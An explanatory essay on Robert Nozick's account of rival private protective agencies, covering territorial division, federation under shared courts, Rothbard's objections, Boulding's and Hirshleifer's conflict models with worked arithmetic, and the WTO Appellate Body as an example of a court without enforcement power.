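# Territorial Division and Federation as Alternatives to a Single Dominant Protective Agency

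## Nozick's three outcomes when protective agencies clash

Territorial division and federation are two ways rival protection firms might settle their conflicts without one absorbing the other. Both ideas come from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society without a government, where people buy protection from private firms. He asked what would happen when two of these firms fought over a case. He thought that one might win outright, each might keep the area around its own base, or the two might agree on a common court.

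Nozick told this story to answer the anarchists. He held that individuals have rights so strong that he took seriously the charge that every state violates them by claiming a monopoly of force and imposing its protection on everyone in its territory. According to *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Murray Rothbard was the main champion of this "individualist anarchism" in the later twentieth century, and Nozick credited a long conversation with him for his own interest in it. Nozick replied that a minimal state, one that only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, would grow out of anarchy by steps that need not violate anyone's rights. The clash between protection firms is an early stage in that process.

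### From feuds to firms

Nozick began with the ideas of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke's "state of nature" has no government, but a moral law forbids anyone to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Anyone who suffers such harm may defend himself, recover damages and punish the offender in proportion to the offence.

Locke admitted that private enforcement of rights would work badly, and Nozick explained why. People who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overestimate the damage and punish too hard. This gives the other side a real grievance, and a feud begins. There is no reliable way to end it. Even if one party announces that he will stop, his enemy can feel safe only if he knows that the first man no longer feels entitled to revenge, and the first man cannot prove this on his own. A weak victim may be unable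 to enforce his rights at all.

Locke saw government as the remedy for the problems of living without a state. Nozick first wanted to know how far people could get through voluntary arrangements, because only then could anyone judge whether government was worse than the problems it was meant to solve.

The simplest arrangement is a mutual-protection association, whose members all respond when any one of them calls for help. But everyone is always on call, and a paranoid or quarrelsome member can summon the rest as easily as a wronged one. The association must also decide what to do when two members quarrel with each other. If it stays out, the members may split into factions. A policy of staying out would also attract aggressors, who could join as many associations as possible to gain immunity from all of them. Nozick therefore expected the surviving associations to adopt some procedure for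 determining which claimant is right.

Through ordinary market exchange, some people then specialise in providing protection for pay, and entrepreneurs sell policies at different prices. The resulting protective agencies are firms that enforce their clients' rights, by force if necessary. They investigate, arrest, judge, punish and collect compensation. They also discourage private revenge by refusing to protect a client from counter-retaliation unless they approved the original retaliation. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the dispute therefore passes to their agencies.

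### Three ways for a clash to end

Suppose Anna's agency concludes that Ben stole her horse, while Ben's agency also investigates and concludes that he bought it. Anna's agency sends men to fetch the horse, and Ben's agency posts men at the stable door. Nozick thought only three outcomes were worth considering.

**One agency wins.** The two agencies fight, and the same one always prevails. The loser's clients find their policies nearly useless against the winner's clients, so they switch to the winner. It becomes the dominant agency, the one that reliably prevails over the others in its area. In an endnote, Nozick raised a case in which agency A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so the agencies can't be ranked. He left it as an exercise for the reader to show that one agency, or one federal structure of agencies, would still end up dominant, and he printed no solution.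 A plausible one is that no agency in such a circle is ever secure, so all of them have a motive to stop fighting and agree on a judge.

**The agencies divide the territory.** Each agency wins the battles fought near its own centre of power, and its advantage fades with distance. Nozick cited the economist Kenneth Boulding for this pattern. People who live in one agency's area but pay the other are poorly protected, so they can either move closer to their agency's headquarters or switch agencies. As they do, a border forms, where Nozick expected about as much conflict as at a border between states.

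**The agencies federate.** The two agencies are evenly matched and their clients live side by side, so no territorial boundary can separate them. They fight often, each winning about half the time, or they foresee this and avoid most of the fighting. Either way, their executives agree to send cases they decide differently to a shared court, or to set rules for which agency may judge which case. Both agencies stay in business, but Nozick described the result as "one unified federal judicial system", and his critics dispute whether such an arrangement amounts to a state.

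The outcome depends on the balance of strength between the agencies and how it varies from place to place. If one agency is stronger everywhere, it takes over everywhere. If each is stronger in some places, they divide the territory with a border. If neither is stronger anywhere, they have reason to set up a court. Nozick did not put it quite this way, but his descriptions fit this account.

Nozick concludes that in all three cases, almost everyone in a given area comes under some common system that judges competing claims and enforces rights. What emerges closely resembles "a minimal state or a group of geographically distinct minimal states". An agency or federation of agencies is dominant only within a territory, and there may be many territories. Nozick declined to say how large a territory would have to be, beyond remarking that three people on a tiny island do not make a state. His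 argument does not show that a single power would emerge over the whole world. He did not consider here whether the pressures that produce a local winner would keep operating between territories until only one power remained.

He was also careful to write "resembling", because a dominant agency still differs from a state in two respects. Some people may refuse to join it and insist on enforcing their own rights, and it protects only those who pay. Nozick addressed these differences later in the book by arguing that the agency may stop such people from using unreliable procedures against its clients, provided it compensates those whom the ban disadvantages. The least expensive way to do so is to protect them against its own clients. Many critics have attacked that argument, but the account of how agencies fight, divide territory or federate does not depend on it.

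### Why protection differs from other goods

Most markets have room for several sellers in the same town, so Nozick needed to explain why protection would tend towards a monopoly without a government to create one.

Nozick's explanation begins with the value of protection, which, unlike the value of a loaf of bread, depends on how strong other people's protection is. A client whose agency loses to his opponent's agency has bought almost nothing in that dispute. Other goods are also valued by comparison, but their sellers don't fight each other. Protective agencies do, because serving one client can mean stopping another agency from serving its own. Nozick concluded that two agencies cannot both sell the strongest protection in one place, since they fight each other as well as compete for customers.

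Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred households quarrel with one another at random and that agency A always beats agency B. A client of B faces a client of A in about one quarrel out of five when A has twenty clients, and in about four out of five once A has eighty. Nozick's "declining spiral" follows because every household that leaves B makes B's policy worse for those that stay, which gives them a reason to leave too.

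The same calculation shows where the spiral would stop. If households quarrel mainly with their neighbours, and A wins only in its own part of the country, then B's clients at the other end seldom come into conflict with A's men and have little reason to switch, so a border forms between the two agencies. If neither agency reliably wins, the spiral does not start.

Nozick made a stronger claim than this arithmetic supports. He wrote that the worth of the weaker product falls "disproportionately" as more people buy the stronger one, but he did not derive this. Rothbard criticized the claim in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a 1977 essay that Mises Daily later republished. He called Nozick's economics unsupported and pointed out that many private firms supply guards and night-watchmen without any sign of a natural monopoly in any area. But those firms work under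 a state that would punish them for fighting one another, so they don't test Nozick's mechanism. Rothbard is still right that the burden of proof lay with Nozick.

On a milder reading, a large agency would attract customers even if agencies never fought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that two clients of the same agency can presumably settle a dispute more cheaply than clients of rival agencies can, which would make a large agency the better buy. But this advantage shrinks once agencies find a cheap way to settle disputes between them, such as a shared court, so on this reading customers have less reason to converge on a single firm when federation works well.

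### An order that nobody planned

Nozick called his story an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith's phrase. Such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed could arise from the actions of people who were not trying to produce it. One of his examples is money. In a barter economy, people begin to accept goods that they know others generally want, which makes those goods more acceptable to the next person, until eventually everyone uses the same medium of exchange without having agreed on one. Another example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which severe residential segregation arises among people who only want, say, 55 per cent of their neighbours to belong to their own group.

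People switch protective agencies to be safe, without intending to found a state, but their combined choices produce a body that judges and enforces for nearly everyone in the area. If Nozick is right, people can leave the state of nature without the compact that Locke thought necessary.

The explanation fits federation less neatly than the other two outcomes because executives deliberately create a court. But they do so to avoid expensive battles, and may not be planning a general legal order for the territory. Rothbard, borrowing from the libertarian writer Roy Childs, made a related complaint about a later stage, when a dominant agency bans its competitors' procedures. He objected that someone has then made a conscious and highly visible decision. That is true, but Nozick's definition allows for conscious decisions and rules out only explanations in which people aim at the overall pattern.

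Nozick also did not claim that any actual state arose in this way. Rothbard replied that every state whose origins are recorded began in violence and conquest, and he thought this defeated Nozick's attempt to justify the state. The objection does less damage to Nozick's account of what rival agencies would do, because that account is a conditional claim about a situation without a government.

### Good faith, outlaw agencies and Rothbard's objection

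In describing these outcomes, Nozick explicitly assumed that each agency "attempts in good faith to act within the limits of Locke's law of nature". An agency that simply attacks people is an outlaw under that law, and he asked what would hold it in check. Other agencies might unite against it. People might refuse to deal with its clients, although Nozick thought this would work only on very optimistic assumptions, because clients could keep their membership secret and a boycott burdens those who carry it out. He put more weight on legitimacy. Citizens often obey a state, pay its taxes and fight its wars because they believe they ought to. An agency that openly plunders can expect no such help from its victims, so it would have a harder time than a predatory state.

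Rothbard objected that battle is incompatible with good faith, because in any fight between two agencies at least one must be committing aggression. The outcomes in which agencies fight, including outright victory, territorial division and one version of federation, therefore contradict Nozick's initial assumption of good faith. Rothbard added that war is expensive and drives clients away, so agencies would name their arbitrators in advance and advertise the fact.

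Nozick never replied to his critics, but his book contains material for an answer to the charge of contradiction. An agency can try in good faith to respect people's rights and still fail. Nozick observed that both parties to a feud can feel wronged even when the facts and the rights are clear, and often the facts or the rights are unclear. Anna's and Ben's agencies may each have examined the sale of the horse honestly and reached opposite conclusions.

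Protective agencies may also disagree about how to try a case. Every trial procedure risks convicting the innocent and letting the guilty go, and Nozick argued that people "with the best will in the world" will balance these risks differently because they differ in how much they fear each error. He thought that people must tolerate procedures roughly as reliable as their own but may forbid far riskier ones. Conflict arises when two groups each consider their own procedure sound and the other's dangerous. A neutral adviser can tell them to choose another procedure to settle the dispute, but they may disagree about that one too, and so on. In the worst case, each side sincerely prefers fighting to accepting an adverse ruling from anyone.

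So the charge of contradiction fails. Rothbard may well be right that in most battles one side is violating somebody's rights, but that side may still be acting in good faith.

This answer creates a problem for Nozick, who wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. An agency that wins its territory through a series of honest mistakes has violated rights along the way. His argument works best if the agencies reach an agreement before any fighting, which is also the course Rothbard thought most likely.

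The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, and the two men disagree less here than Rothbard suggested, since Nozick himself allowed that agencies might agree on a court without fighting or after a few skirmishes. They still differ on whether a markedly stronger agency would sign such an agreement. Rothbard expected its clients to desert it if it chose war over arbitration. Nozick's account of what makes protection worth buying suggests that some of them might prefer an agency that never has to accept an arbitrator's ruling against them. Which motive is stronger presumably depends on how much a battle costs and how one-sided it is likely to be, and neither man offered a way to estimate this.

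## Division by territory: where the border falls and what moves it

Nozick described territorial division in a few sentences and did not work out where the border between two agencies would fall. He referred readers to chapter 12 of Boulding's *Conflict and Defense* (1962) for that in an endnote. Boulding was writing about countries, but his reasoning applies to any two powers that must travel to fight.

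### Boulding's line

Boulding's simplest world contains two countries, A and B, at opposite ends of a straight line. Each has a home strength, which is the force it can use at its own base. Its usable strength falls with every mile its men travel, at a rate called the loss-of-strength gradient. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the countries are equally strong at some point between their bases, even though one has more military power overall. This point is the border, and each country can expect to win on its own side of it.

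The border takes only a little algebra. Write S_A and S_B for the two home strengths, D for the distance between the bases, and g for the gradient, which for now is the same for both sides. At a point x miles from A, A's strength is S_A − gx. B's men have come D − x miles to get there, so B's strength is S_B − g(D − x). Setting the two equal and solving for x gives

x = (S_A − S_B + gD) / 2g

or, in a form that is easier to read,

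x = D/2 + (S_A − S_B) / 2g.

The border is shifted from the midpoint between the bases towards the weaker side by the gap in home strength divided by twice the gradient. B survives if the border stops short of B's own base, which happens when S_A − S_B is less than gD, meaning that A would lose more strength over the distance between the bases than its lead in home strength.

Suppose agency A has the equivalent of 100 guards at its headquarters, B has 80 at its own, and 50 miles of road separate them. If each agency loses the equivalent of one guard for every mile from its headquarters, the border lies 35 miles from A, where both sides have a strength of 65. B keeps the remaining 15 miles. If the loss falls to 0.4 guards per mile, the border moves to B's headquarters. If the loss is any smaller, A is stronger than B everywhere, including at B's headquarters.

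In this example, better roads ruin B, even though both agencies use them and neither has hired or lost any guards. B was relying on the journey to offset A's advantage.

### What moves the border

Hiring also moves the border, and moves it further when the gradient is low. Each extra guard gains A half a mile at a gradient of 1 and a full mile at 0.5. If both agencies hire fifty more guards, the border doesn't move, because only the difference between their numbers enters the formula. But if both double in size, the difference doubles too, and at a gradient of 1 the border moves from 35 miles to 45. If B instead stays at 80 guards, the border reaches B's base when A has 130. Military Strategy Magazine describes the situation beyond that point, in which B cannot match A's strength anywhere.

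The two sides may also lose strength at different rates, perhaps because B's men know the hills and A's do not. This changes how much land B holds, but only A's rate affects whether B survives at home, since B's guards need not travel to defend their headquarters. A can reduce its rate of loss by building guard posts along the road. If the posts halve its losses over the first thirty miles, A reaches that point with a strength of 85 instead of 70, and the border moves from 35 miles to 42.5.

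If the gradient is very steep, the two territories don't meet. At a loss of five guards per mile, A's reach ends after 20 miles and B's after 16, which leaves 14 miles in the middle where neither can enforce anything. People living there are back in Locke's state of nature, and a third agency might set up among them.

If the territories did meet, a third agency would need enough strength to match whichever neighbour was stronger at its location, which the same arithmetic gives. With a gradient of 1, it would need 75 at the midpoint but only 65 at the border, where the requirement is lowest. With a gradient of 0.5, it would need 77.5 even at the border. Places where travel is difficult therefore have room for more and smaller agencies.

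So far home strength has been a fixed number. This is doubtful for a firm, because customers pay for guards, and an agency that gains territory gains customers. Suppose each mile of territory adds k units to its owner's strength, and let S_A and S_B now stand for the strengths the agencies would have if they held equal territory. The border then settles at

x = D/2 + (S_A − S_B) / 2(g − k).

The effect is the same as lowering the gradient by k. In the example with g = 1, a k of 0.5 moves the border from 35 miles to 45, and a k of 0.6 moves it to B's headquarters. If k is as large as g, no border is stable. Any lead, however small, gains A some land, and A uses the revenue from that land to hire more guards and take more land until B has none left. This is Nozick's declining spiral applied to territory. Distance stops the spiral only if an agency loses more strength by extending its reach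 a mile than it can buy with the revenue from customers on that mile.

### Clients who move, switch or stay put

A border will not end the quarrels between the two agencies if clients of both live on each side of it, because the agencies will still have to deal with each other on both sides. Nozick expected this mixing to end as clients on the wrong side moved or changed agencies.

Ben pays agency B but lives ten miles from the headquarters of agency A, which protects Anna. In his village, A has a strength of 90, and B, whose headquarters is forty miles away, has a strength of 40. If A's men come to fetch the horse, B cannot stop them. Ben's policy would be a good one if he lived next door to B, but it is worth almost nothing where he lives, so he either moves closer to B or switches to A.

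Sorting makes conflict between the agencies much rarer. Suppose households are spread evenly along the fifty miles and quarrel only with others within a mile. If half the households in every village pay A and half pay B, about half of all quarrels set the two agencies against each other. Once everyone has sorted, only quarrels across the border do, about one in a hundred.

The agencies are also evenly matched at the border, so neither can count on winning the fights that remain there. But even if the border is as troubled as one between states, total fighting can fall a great deal, because most people live too far from the border to be involved.

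This process resembles Schelling's model of segregation, but it should run faster. Schelling's residents have to move to change their surroundings, whereas a client can switch agencies without moving. The client also doesn't need any preference about who his neighbours are, because he only has to notice which agency's men win in his village.

Under territorial division, a client gives up his choice of agency. People who live near A will buy from A even if B charges less or runs fairer trials, because B cannot enforce its verdicts there. They can still threaten to leave, so A can charge a client no more than B charges in its own territory plus whatever the move would cost him. This limits A's prices tightly for a young labourer near the border, but only loosely for a shopkeeper who has a large family and lives next to A's headquarters.

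Nozick did not discuss people who can neither move nor switch agencies. Ben may be unable to move because nobody will buy his farm. He may be unable to switch to agency A because it won't insure someone with so many enemies among its clients, or he may sincerely believe that A's trials would convict him of things he hasn't done. Sorting fails for him, so his disputes continue deep inside A's territory, where his own agency is weakest, instead of moving to the border.

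If a client of B lives on A's side of the border, B could drop him, send guards to fights that it will usually lose, or bargain with A. A bargain is most likely if A also has clients on B's side, because each agency then has people whom only the other can protect. The agencies might agree to treat these people decently and settle their cases by common rules, which would be a limited form of federation within a territorial division. If only B has stranded clients, it has little to offer A in return for protecting them.

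If A stops Ben from enforcing his own rights, Nozick's principles oblige it to compensate him, even if no one bargains for him. The cheapest way to do so is to protect him. But A is also the only power near Ben that could enforce this duty. Ben therefore depends on A's assumed good faith far more than a client who can leave does. Good faith also doesn't limit the price, since an agency that respects everyone's rights may still charge a captive customer whatever he can pay.

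Yet a lack of exit can also help people cooperate. According to an Econlib essay (2007), Elinor Ostrom found in her case studies of shared resources that self-enforcing arrangements work well only where the area has clear limits and the membership is fixed. Someone who can easily leave can cheat his neighbours and go. So territorial division may help people inside a territory keep order among themselves while making it harder for them to resist the agency that protects them.

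### Hirshleifer's conditions for a lasting division

In Boulding's model, whichever side is stronger at a given spot wins there. Real fights are less predictable, and extra guards may add little to an agency that already has plenty. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer made these points central to a model that has no map. He asked when rivals can go on seizing and defending resources with nobody above them to regulate the contest. He called this condition anarchy and argued that it is a spontaneous order, though a fragile one.

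Each side divides what it controls between producing things and fighting over resources. How much the fighting gains depends on both sides' efforts and on a number, m, that Hirshleifer called the decisiveness parameter. If F_A and F_B are the two efforts, A's share of the resources stands to B's share as

(F_A / F_B)^m.

Suppose A puts in four times as much effort as B. If m is 0.5, A gets twice as much as B. If m is 1, it gets four times as much, and if m is 2, sixteen times. A low m fits conditions where thick walls and strong defenders protect territory, as in medieval Europe, and a high m fits conditions where a modest advantage wins nearly everything. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, applied the same analysis to strikes, litigation and crime, so m can describe agencies that fight mostly through lawyers as well as those that fight with armies.

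Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that returns to fighting diminish strongly, and each side's income stays above a viability minimum, the least it needs to keep going.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness (m) above one. Above that value, the stronger side's lead grows each time the contest is repeated, provided both sides always spend the same fraction of their holdings on it. Suppose the contest is repeated every year and A begins with four times as much as B. If m is 0.5, the ratio falls to 2 to 1 after a year, then to about 1.4 to 1, and keeps falling towards equality. If m is exactly 1, the ratio stays at 4 to 1. If m is 2, it rises to 16 to 1 and then to 256 to 1. When m is above one, a side that foresees this growing gap has a reason to attack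 early.

The income condition can fail well before decisiveness reaches one. Take two equal sides that share 100 units of resources, and let each choose the fraction f of its holdings that it will spend on fighting in order to maximise its income over the long run. The division settles where fighting no longer changes it, and there A's share stands to B's as

(f_A / f_B)^(m / (1 − m)).

If one side spends twice the fraction of its resources on fighting that the other does, it ends up with twice the other's resources at m = 0.5 and 512 times the other's at m = 0.9. Both sides therefore spend more on fighting as m rises. When each side's spending is its best reply to the other's, both spend the fraction m / (2 − m) of their resources on fighting, and the rest becomes income.

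| Decisiveness (m) | Fraction spent on fighting | Income left to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |

If each side needs an income of 20 to survive, the division fails once m rises above 0.75, even though a lead would not yet tend to grow. The two sides are evenly matched, but they spend so much on guards that they can't live on what is left. A third equal side makes this worse. At m = 0.5, each of three sides spends 40 per cent of its holdings on fighting and has an income of 20, compared with 33 when there are two sides.

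Hirshleifer thought that anarchy might break down into a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or into what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone takes what they can and moves on, like fish in the open sea. Hierarchy seems the natural result when decisiveness is too high, since one side ends up with nearly everything, and amorphy when incomes are too low for anyone to pay for a defence. For protective agencies, amorphy would presumably mean that the firms go bankrupt and their clients go back to guarding their own property.

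Hausken disputes the result. Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor, but a side usually consists of many people, each of whom would rather let the others fight. When Hausken added this collective action problem, he found that the mixture of fighting and production was stable even with decisiveness above one and strict income requirements. As decisiveness increased, the mixture became gradually easier to disrupt but did not suddenly collapse.

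Which model fits protective agencies depends on how they are organised. The mutual-protection associations in Nozick's story, where every member must turn out when called, have the problem that Hausken describes. A firm that hires guards with its clients' fees has largely solved that problem, so it is more like Hirshleifer's single actor. If that is right, the change from associations to professional agencies makes protection more reliable for each client but a lasting division between the agencies less likely. Neither economist was writing about Nozick's agencies, so this applies their results to a case they did not test.

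Boulding and Hirshleifer give different reasons why a stronger power might stop short of taking everything. Its advantage may run out with distance, or additional force may gain it less and less. Either can protect a weaker agency to some extent when the other is missing. Agency B might survive despite good roads if its walls are hard to storm, or despite poor walls if A's men arrive exhausted. An agency with neither defence needs to be about as strong as its rival to survive.

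In *Nonparasitic Warlords and Geographic Distance*, Hionis places two warlords at opposite ends of a line, as in Boulding. Each divides his resources among extracting natural resources, producing goods and fighting the other. The warlord closer to the point of conflict hires fewer warriors and puts more into production. Applied to agencies, this means that the local firm can defend a village more cheaply than the distant one. If the local firm passes on part of the saving as lower fees, clients have a reason to buy locally even if they never expect a fight.

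### Evidence on distance

Whether real borders behave like this depends partly on people and partly on technology, and there is some experimental evidence about people. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* adds economies of scale in producing violence to Boulding's gradient, and reports an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict, which a participant pays whatever the size of the fight. Higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely, as the theory predicted, and the typical participant's behaviour stayed close to the prediction in every version of the experiment.

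An agency weighs the cost of entering a village against the expected gain, as a shop does when deciding whether to open a branch. If sending a party to a village near B's base costs A ten units and A can expect to gain only five, A stays away and B has the village to itself. If sending a party costs almost nothing, both agencies may send parties to the same villages. Costs that discourage small raids therefore help keep a border sharp, even when they do not change which side would win a battle.

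The experiment supports the claim that people divide territory when costs give them reason to. It cannot show how fast strength falls with distance outside the laboratory, because the experimenters set the costs themselves. Scholars of international relations still disagree about whether disputes are more likely when two states are equally strong or when one is much stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), a more recent article, argues that they have generally overlooked the loss-of-strength gradient. The agencies in the example show why this could matter. A is a quarter stronger than B when each is measured at home, but they are equal at the border, and thirty miles closer to A's headquarters B has less than half of A's strength. Someone who compared only their strength at headquarters would miss that they are equal at the border, where a fight is most likely to be close.

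Nozick's argument requires only a gradient steep enough to use up the stronger agency's lead before its men reach the weaker agency's base. How steep that is depends on roads, weapons and the size of the lead. If the gradient fell to zero, B could survive only by matching A's strength. Two equal agencies might both stay in business, but neither would be stronger in any place, so there would be nowhere to put a border. They would have to keep fighting over the same villages or find a judge.

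## Federation under a shared court: how it works and whether it is a state

Evenly matched agencies with clients in the same villages can find a judge in several ways, some of which require them to give up much more power than others. At least four arrangements fit what Nozick treated as a single outcome, a shared court with rules about jurisdiction. People disagree about whether a federation is a state partly because they have different arrangements in mind.

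### Four arrangements

The lightest arrangement is a rule about which agency judges which case. Anna's and Ben's agencies might agree that the agency of the accused always decides. Ben's agency would then try the horse case, and Anna's would accept the result because it would try its own clients when Ben's neighbours accused them. This requires no new court. In the essay that Mises Daily republished, Rothbard claimed that something similar happened after the fall of Rome, when tribes lived side by side, each man under his own tribe's law, and had agreed ways of settling cases between them.

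Under such a rule, each agency judges its own clients and has a reason to let them off. The rule also needs interpreting. If the agency where the dispute arose decides the case, the two sides can disagree about whether Ben took the horse at Anna's farm or paid for it at the market, and they again need a judge. Nozick expected complications, and to show how complex the rules could become, he cited the American Law Institute's work on the conflict of laws, the branch of law that settles which jurisdiction's rules govern a case.

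In case-by-case arbitration, the agencies choose an arbitrator both can accept, and his authority ends with the dispute. Rothbard worked out a version in *For a New Liberty* (1973), which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised for Econlib. In the example, a thief robs Jones. Jones's court, the Prudential, finds Brown guilty, but Brown's court, the Metropolitan, finds him innocent. The two courts then go to an appeals judge, and any verdict that two courts share is binding. No one has to be the permanent appeals judge. Agencies would do well to name their arbitrators before a dispute arises, since afterwards each side will hold out for whoever seems likely to favour it.

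In a standing shared court, the same judges hear every case that the agencies decide differently. People can tell from past rulings how a new case will probably go, so agencies can settle many disputes without a hearing. The agencies have to pay the judges even in years with few cases, and they give up the chance to pick a friendlier judge next time. The court has no guards, so if it orders Ben to return the horse, Ben's agency has to make him do it.

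A court with its own force can send guards to Ben's stable, but what it can enforce depends on how many guards it has. Suppose each of the two agencies has 100. A court with 30 could join whichever agency obeyed its ruling and outnumber the other, but it could do nothing if both ignored it. A court with 250 could defeat the two together. It would then be the dominant agency in the area, whatever its members called it, and federation would have turned into Nozick's first outcome.

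### Why evenly matched agencies would agree

Suppose the horse is worth 10 to whichever agency wins it, a fight costs each side 3, and a hearing costs each side 0.5. Evenly matched agencies each win half their fights, so a fight is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to each on average. A fair court also finds for each agency half the time, so a hearing is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 on average, and both agencies do better in court.

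In general, an agency prefers fighting only if

p > q + (c − f)/v,

where p is its chance of winning the fight, q its chance of winning in court, c the cost of the fight, f the cost of the hearing and v the value of the case. With these numbers it must expect to win more than 75 per cent of its fights. If Rothbard is right and each fight also costs an agency customers, worth 2 say, then c is 5 and the threshold rises to 95 per cent. So Rothbard and Nozick could both be right, about agencies with different leads and different customers.

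A much stronger agency might still sign if the court favoured it. With c at 3, an agency that wins nine fights in ten gets 6 from a fight, so it would accept a court that found for it at least 65 per cent of the time. Its rival gets −2 from a fight and 3 from such a court. Both agencies gain, as long as the weaker one would otherwise go on resisting. The bargain harms the weaker agency's clients, who lose cases they should win. Agencies acting in good faith could not openly agree to a biased court, but they might get much the same result from a jurisdiction rule that let the stronger agency judge more of the cases.

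When two agencies' clients live intermixed, they bring in enough cases to pay for a court. In an area with 1,000 quarrels a year, about 500 will involve both agencies if each has half the households in every village. If the agencies disagree about one in five of these, they have about 100 cases to settle. If the households have instead sorted themselves behind a border, only about ten quarrels cross it, and the agencies disagree about two. If a hearing saves the two sides a combined 5 units of money and a standing court costs 100 a year, the court needs 20 cases a year to pay for itself. The intermixed agencies therefore have reason to set one up, while agencies with a border would probably call in an arbitrator when they needed one.

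### Three agencies in a circle

Nozick's endnote about agencies that can't be ranked describes a harder case, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The philosopher John Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, compared this to the boxers Muhammad Ali, George Foreman and Joe Frazier, and asked why anyone should expect it to produce a single judicial system. Would A make one deal with B and another with C? Why would A deal with B at all?

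Competition for customers won't produce a winner by itself. Let a, b and c be the three agencies' shares of the households, and suppose that people quarrel at random. A's clients win against B's, B's against C's, and C's against A's, so the three agencies' policies are worth b − c, c − a and a − b respectively. If the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, C has the fewest clients but the best policy, because half the people its clients might quarrel with belong to A. Customers move to C, which makes B more attractive, and B's growth then makes A more attractive. If each agency's share grows at a rate proportional to the worth of its policy, the three growth rates always add up to zero. The product of the three shares therefore never changes, so none of them can fall to zero.

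Real firms have rent to pay, so one might close when its share was low. If B closed, only A and C would remain, and C, which always beats A, would become dominant. That is one way to complete Nozick's exercise. But A can foresee this, so it has reason to keep B in business, even though A wins every fight between them. Conspiracies are risky for the same reason. If A and B joined to destroy C, B would then face A alone. In any pair that attacks the third agency, one member would be the next victim, so it should refuse unless the two firms merge completely.

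The remaining option is an agreement, and its form answers Sanders's questions. Suppose the winner in each pair takes 4 a year from the loser, and each side spends 1 on the fighting. A gains 3 from B and loses 5 to C, so it ends the year at −2, as the others do. If A agreed to a fair court with B alone, it would give up the 3 and end at −5. No pair will sign a separate deal, because the stronger partner would always lose by it. If all three sign together, each gives up the 3 it was gaining and avoids the 5 it was losing, so everyone moves from −2 to about zero.

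The agencies can also police the agreement themselves. If A starts robbing B again, B can't stop it, but C can, and C would profit from doing so. B needs to know whether C is punishing A or robbing it, because B should resume its own war on C only in the second case. Three separate arbitrators might disagree, so the agencies need a common finding about who broke the agreement. This need is a better argument for a unified system than any that Nozick gave. A common finding requires a shared court, though not one with its own force, or at least a shared record of who has disobeyed.

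### Obedience without a superior

When a shared court rules against an agency and has no guards to send, the agency obeys only if disobedience would cost it more. Suppose that peace with the other agency is worth b per round, that a ruling costs L now, and that refusing to obey ends the peace for good. The agency also cares less about later gains than about present ones, and counts each round at a fraction δ of the one before. If it obeys, it pays L and keeps future gains worth

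δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ).

If it refuses, it saves L and loses all of those gains. It therefore obeys when L is at most δb/(1 − δ).

With b = 5 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 4.5/0.1 = 45. The agency will give back a horse worth 10, or even four such horses, but it won't hand over a headquarters worth 200. So a court without force can settle everyday disputes for years and then fail in the first case that threatens a member's survival.

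The limit also depends heavily on how long the agencies expect to keep dealing with each other. If the relationship has a 30 per cent chance of ending each round anyway, because one agency may go bankrupt or move away, the effective weight on the next round is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The limit falls to 3.15/0.37, or about 8.5, and the agency will no longer give up the horse. An agency that thinks it will soon be strong enough to win without the court is in a similar position, because it expects the present bargain to lose most of its value soon.

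Agencies can raise the limit by leaving something valuable with a third party and forfeiting it if they disobey. A deposit of 30 would raise the limit from 45 to about 75. Nozick asked which agency would enforce the contract to forfeit the deposit. The deposit helps only if neither side can rob or bribe the third party.

Several agencies acting together can also raise the limit. If an agency gains 5 a round from peace with each of five others, and all five would stop dealing with it after a refusal, its limit is 225. The philosopher Eric Mack, in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, thought that customers would help, because almost nobody wants to buy protection from a firm that has refused to join a network for settling disputes. If customers choose a network for the safety of its procedures rather than a firm for its strength, many firms can operate within that network.

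Caplan similarly argued that Rothbard's system is a plausible Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only his own behaviour. A police firm that stopped settling disputes peacefully would face soaring costs and lose most of its customers. But Caplan thought there are many other equilibria. If every agency expects the others to fight next year whatever it does, the future peace is worth nothing, the limit is zero, and no agency obeys any ruling. The condition shows that obedience can last once people expect it, but not how they would come to expect it. One of the few suggestions is Nozick's picture of executives who are tired of losing half their battles.

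### The World Trade Organization's missing court

Governments have tried a standing court that had no power to enforce its rulings. Members of the World Trade Organization take trade disputes to panels, and from 1995 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body. If the loser kept an illegal tariff or subsidy, the winner could get permission to raise its own tariffs against the loser by a similar amount.

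For many years this was often enough. After the United States lost a case about its cotton subsidies, it agreed in 2010 to pay about 147 million dollars a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil held off retaliating. That was little compared with the value of American trade, so the condition correctly predicts the settlement.

It fits what happened next less well. Successive American administrations complained that the Appellate Body went beyond the treaties, treated its past rulings as binding precedent and limited the duties the United States could put on unfairly cheap imports. Appointments needed the agreement of every WTO member. The United States withheld its agreement, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members left to hear new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020. A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by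 appealing, because the ruling has no effect while the appeal is pending and the Appellate Body cannot hear it. Both Indonesia and the United States have done this.

The United States disabled the court even though no single ruling had cost it more than its future trade was worth. The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that a member who stops obeying loses all the benefits of peace. Other governments kept trading with the United States because stopping would have hurt them too. The condition should therefore count only the part of b that a member would lose by disobeying. If an agency gets 5 a round from peace but would lose only 1 by disobeying, its limit is 9 instead of 45. A threat to end all cooperation is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the others as much as the offender.

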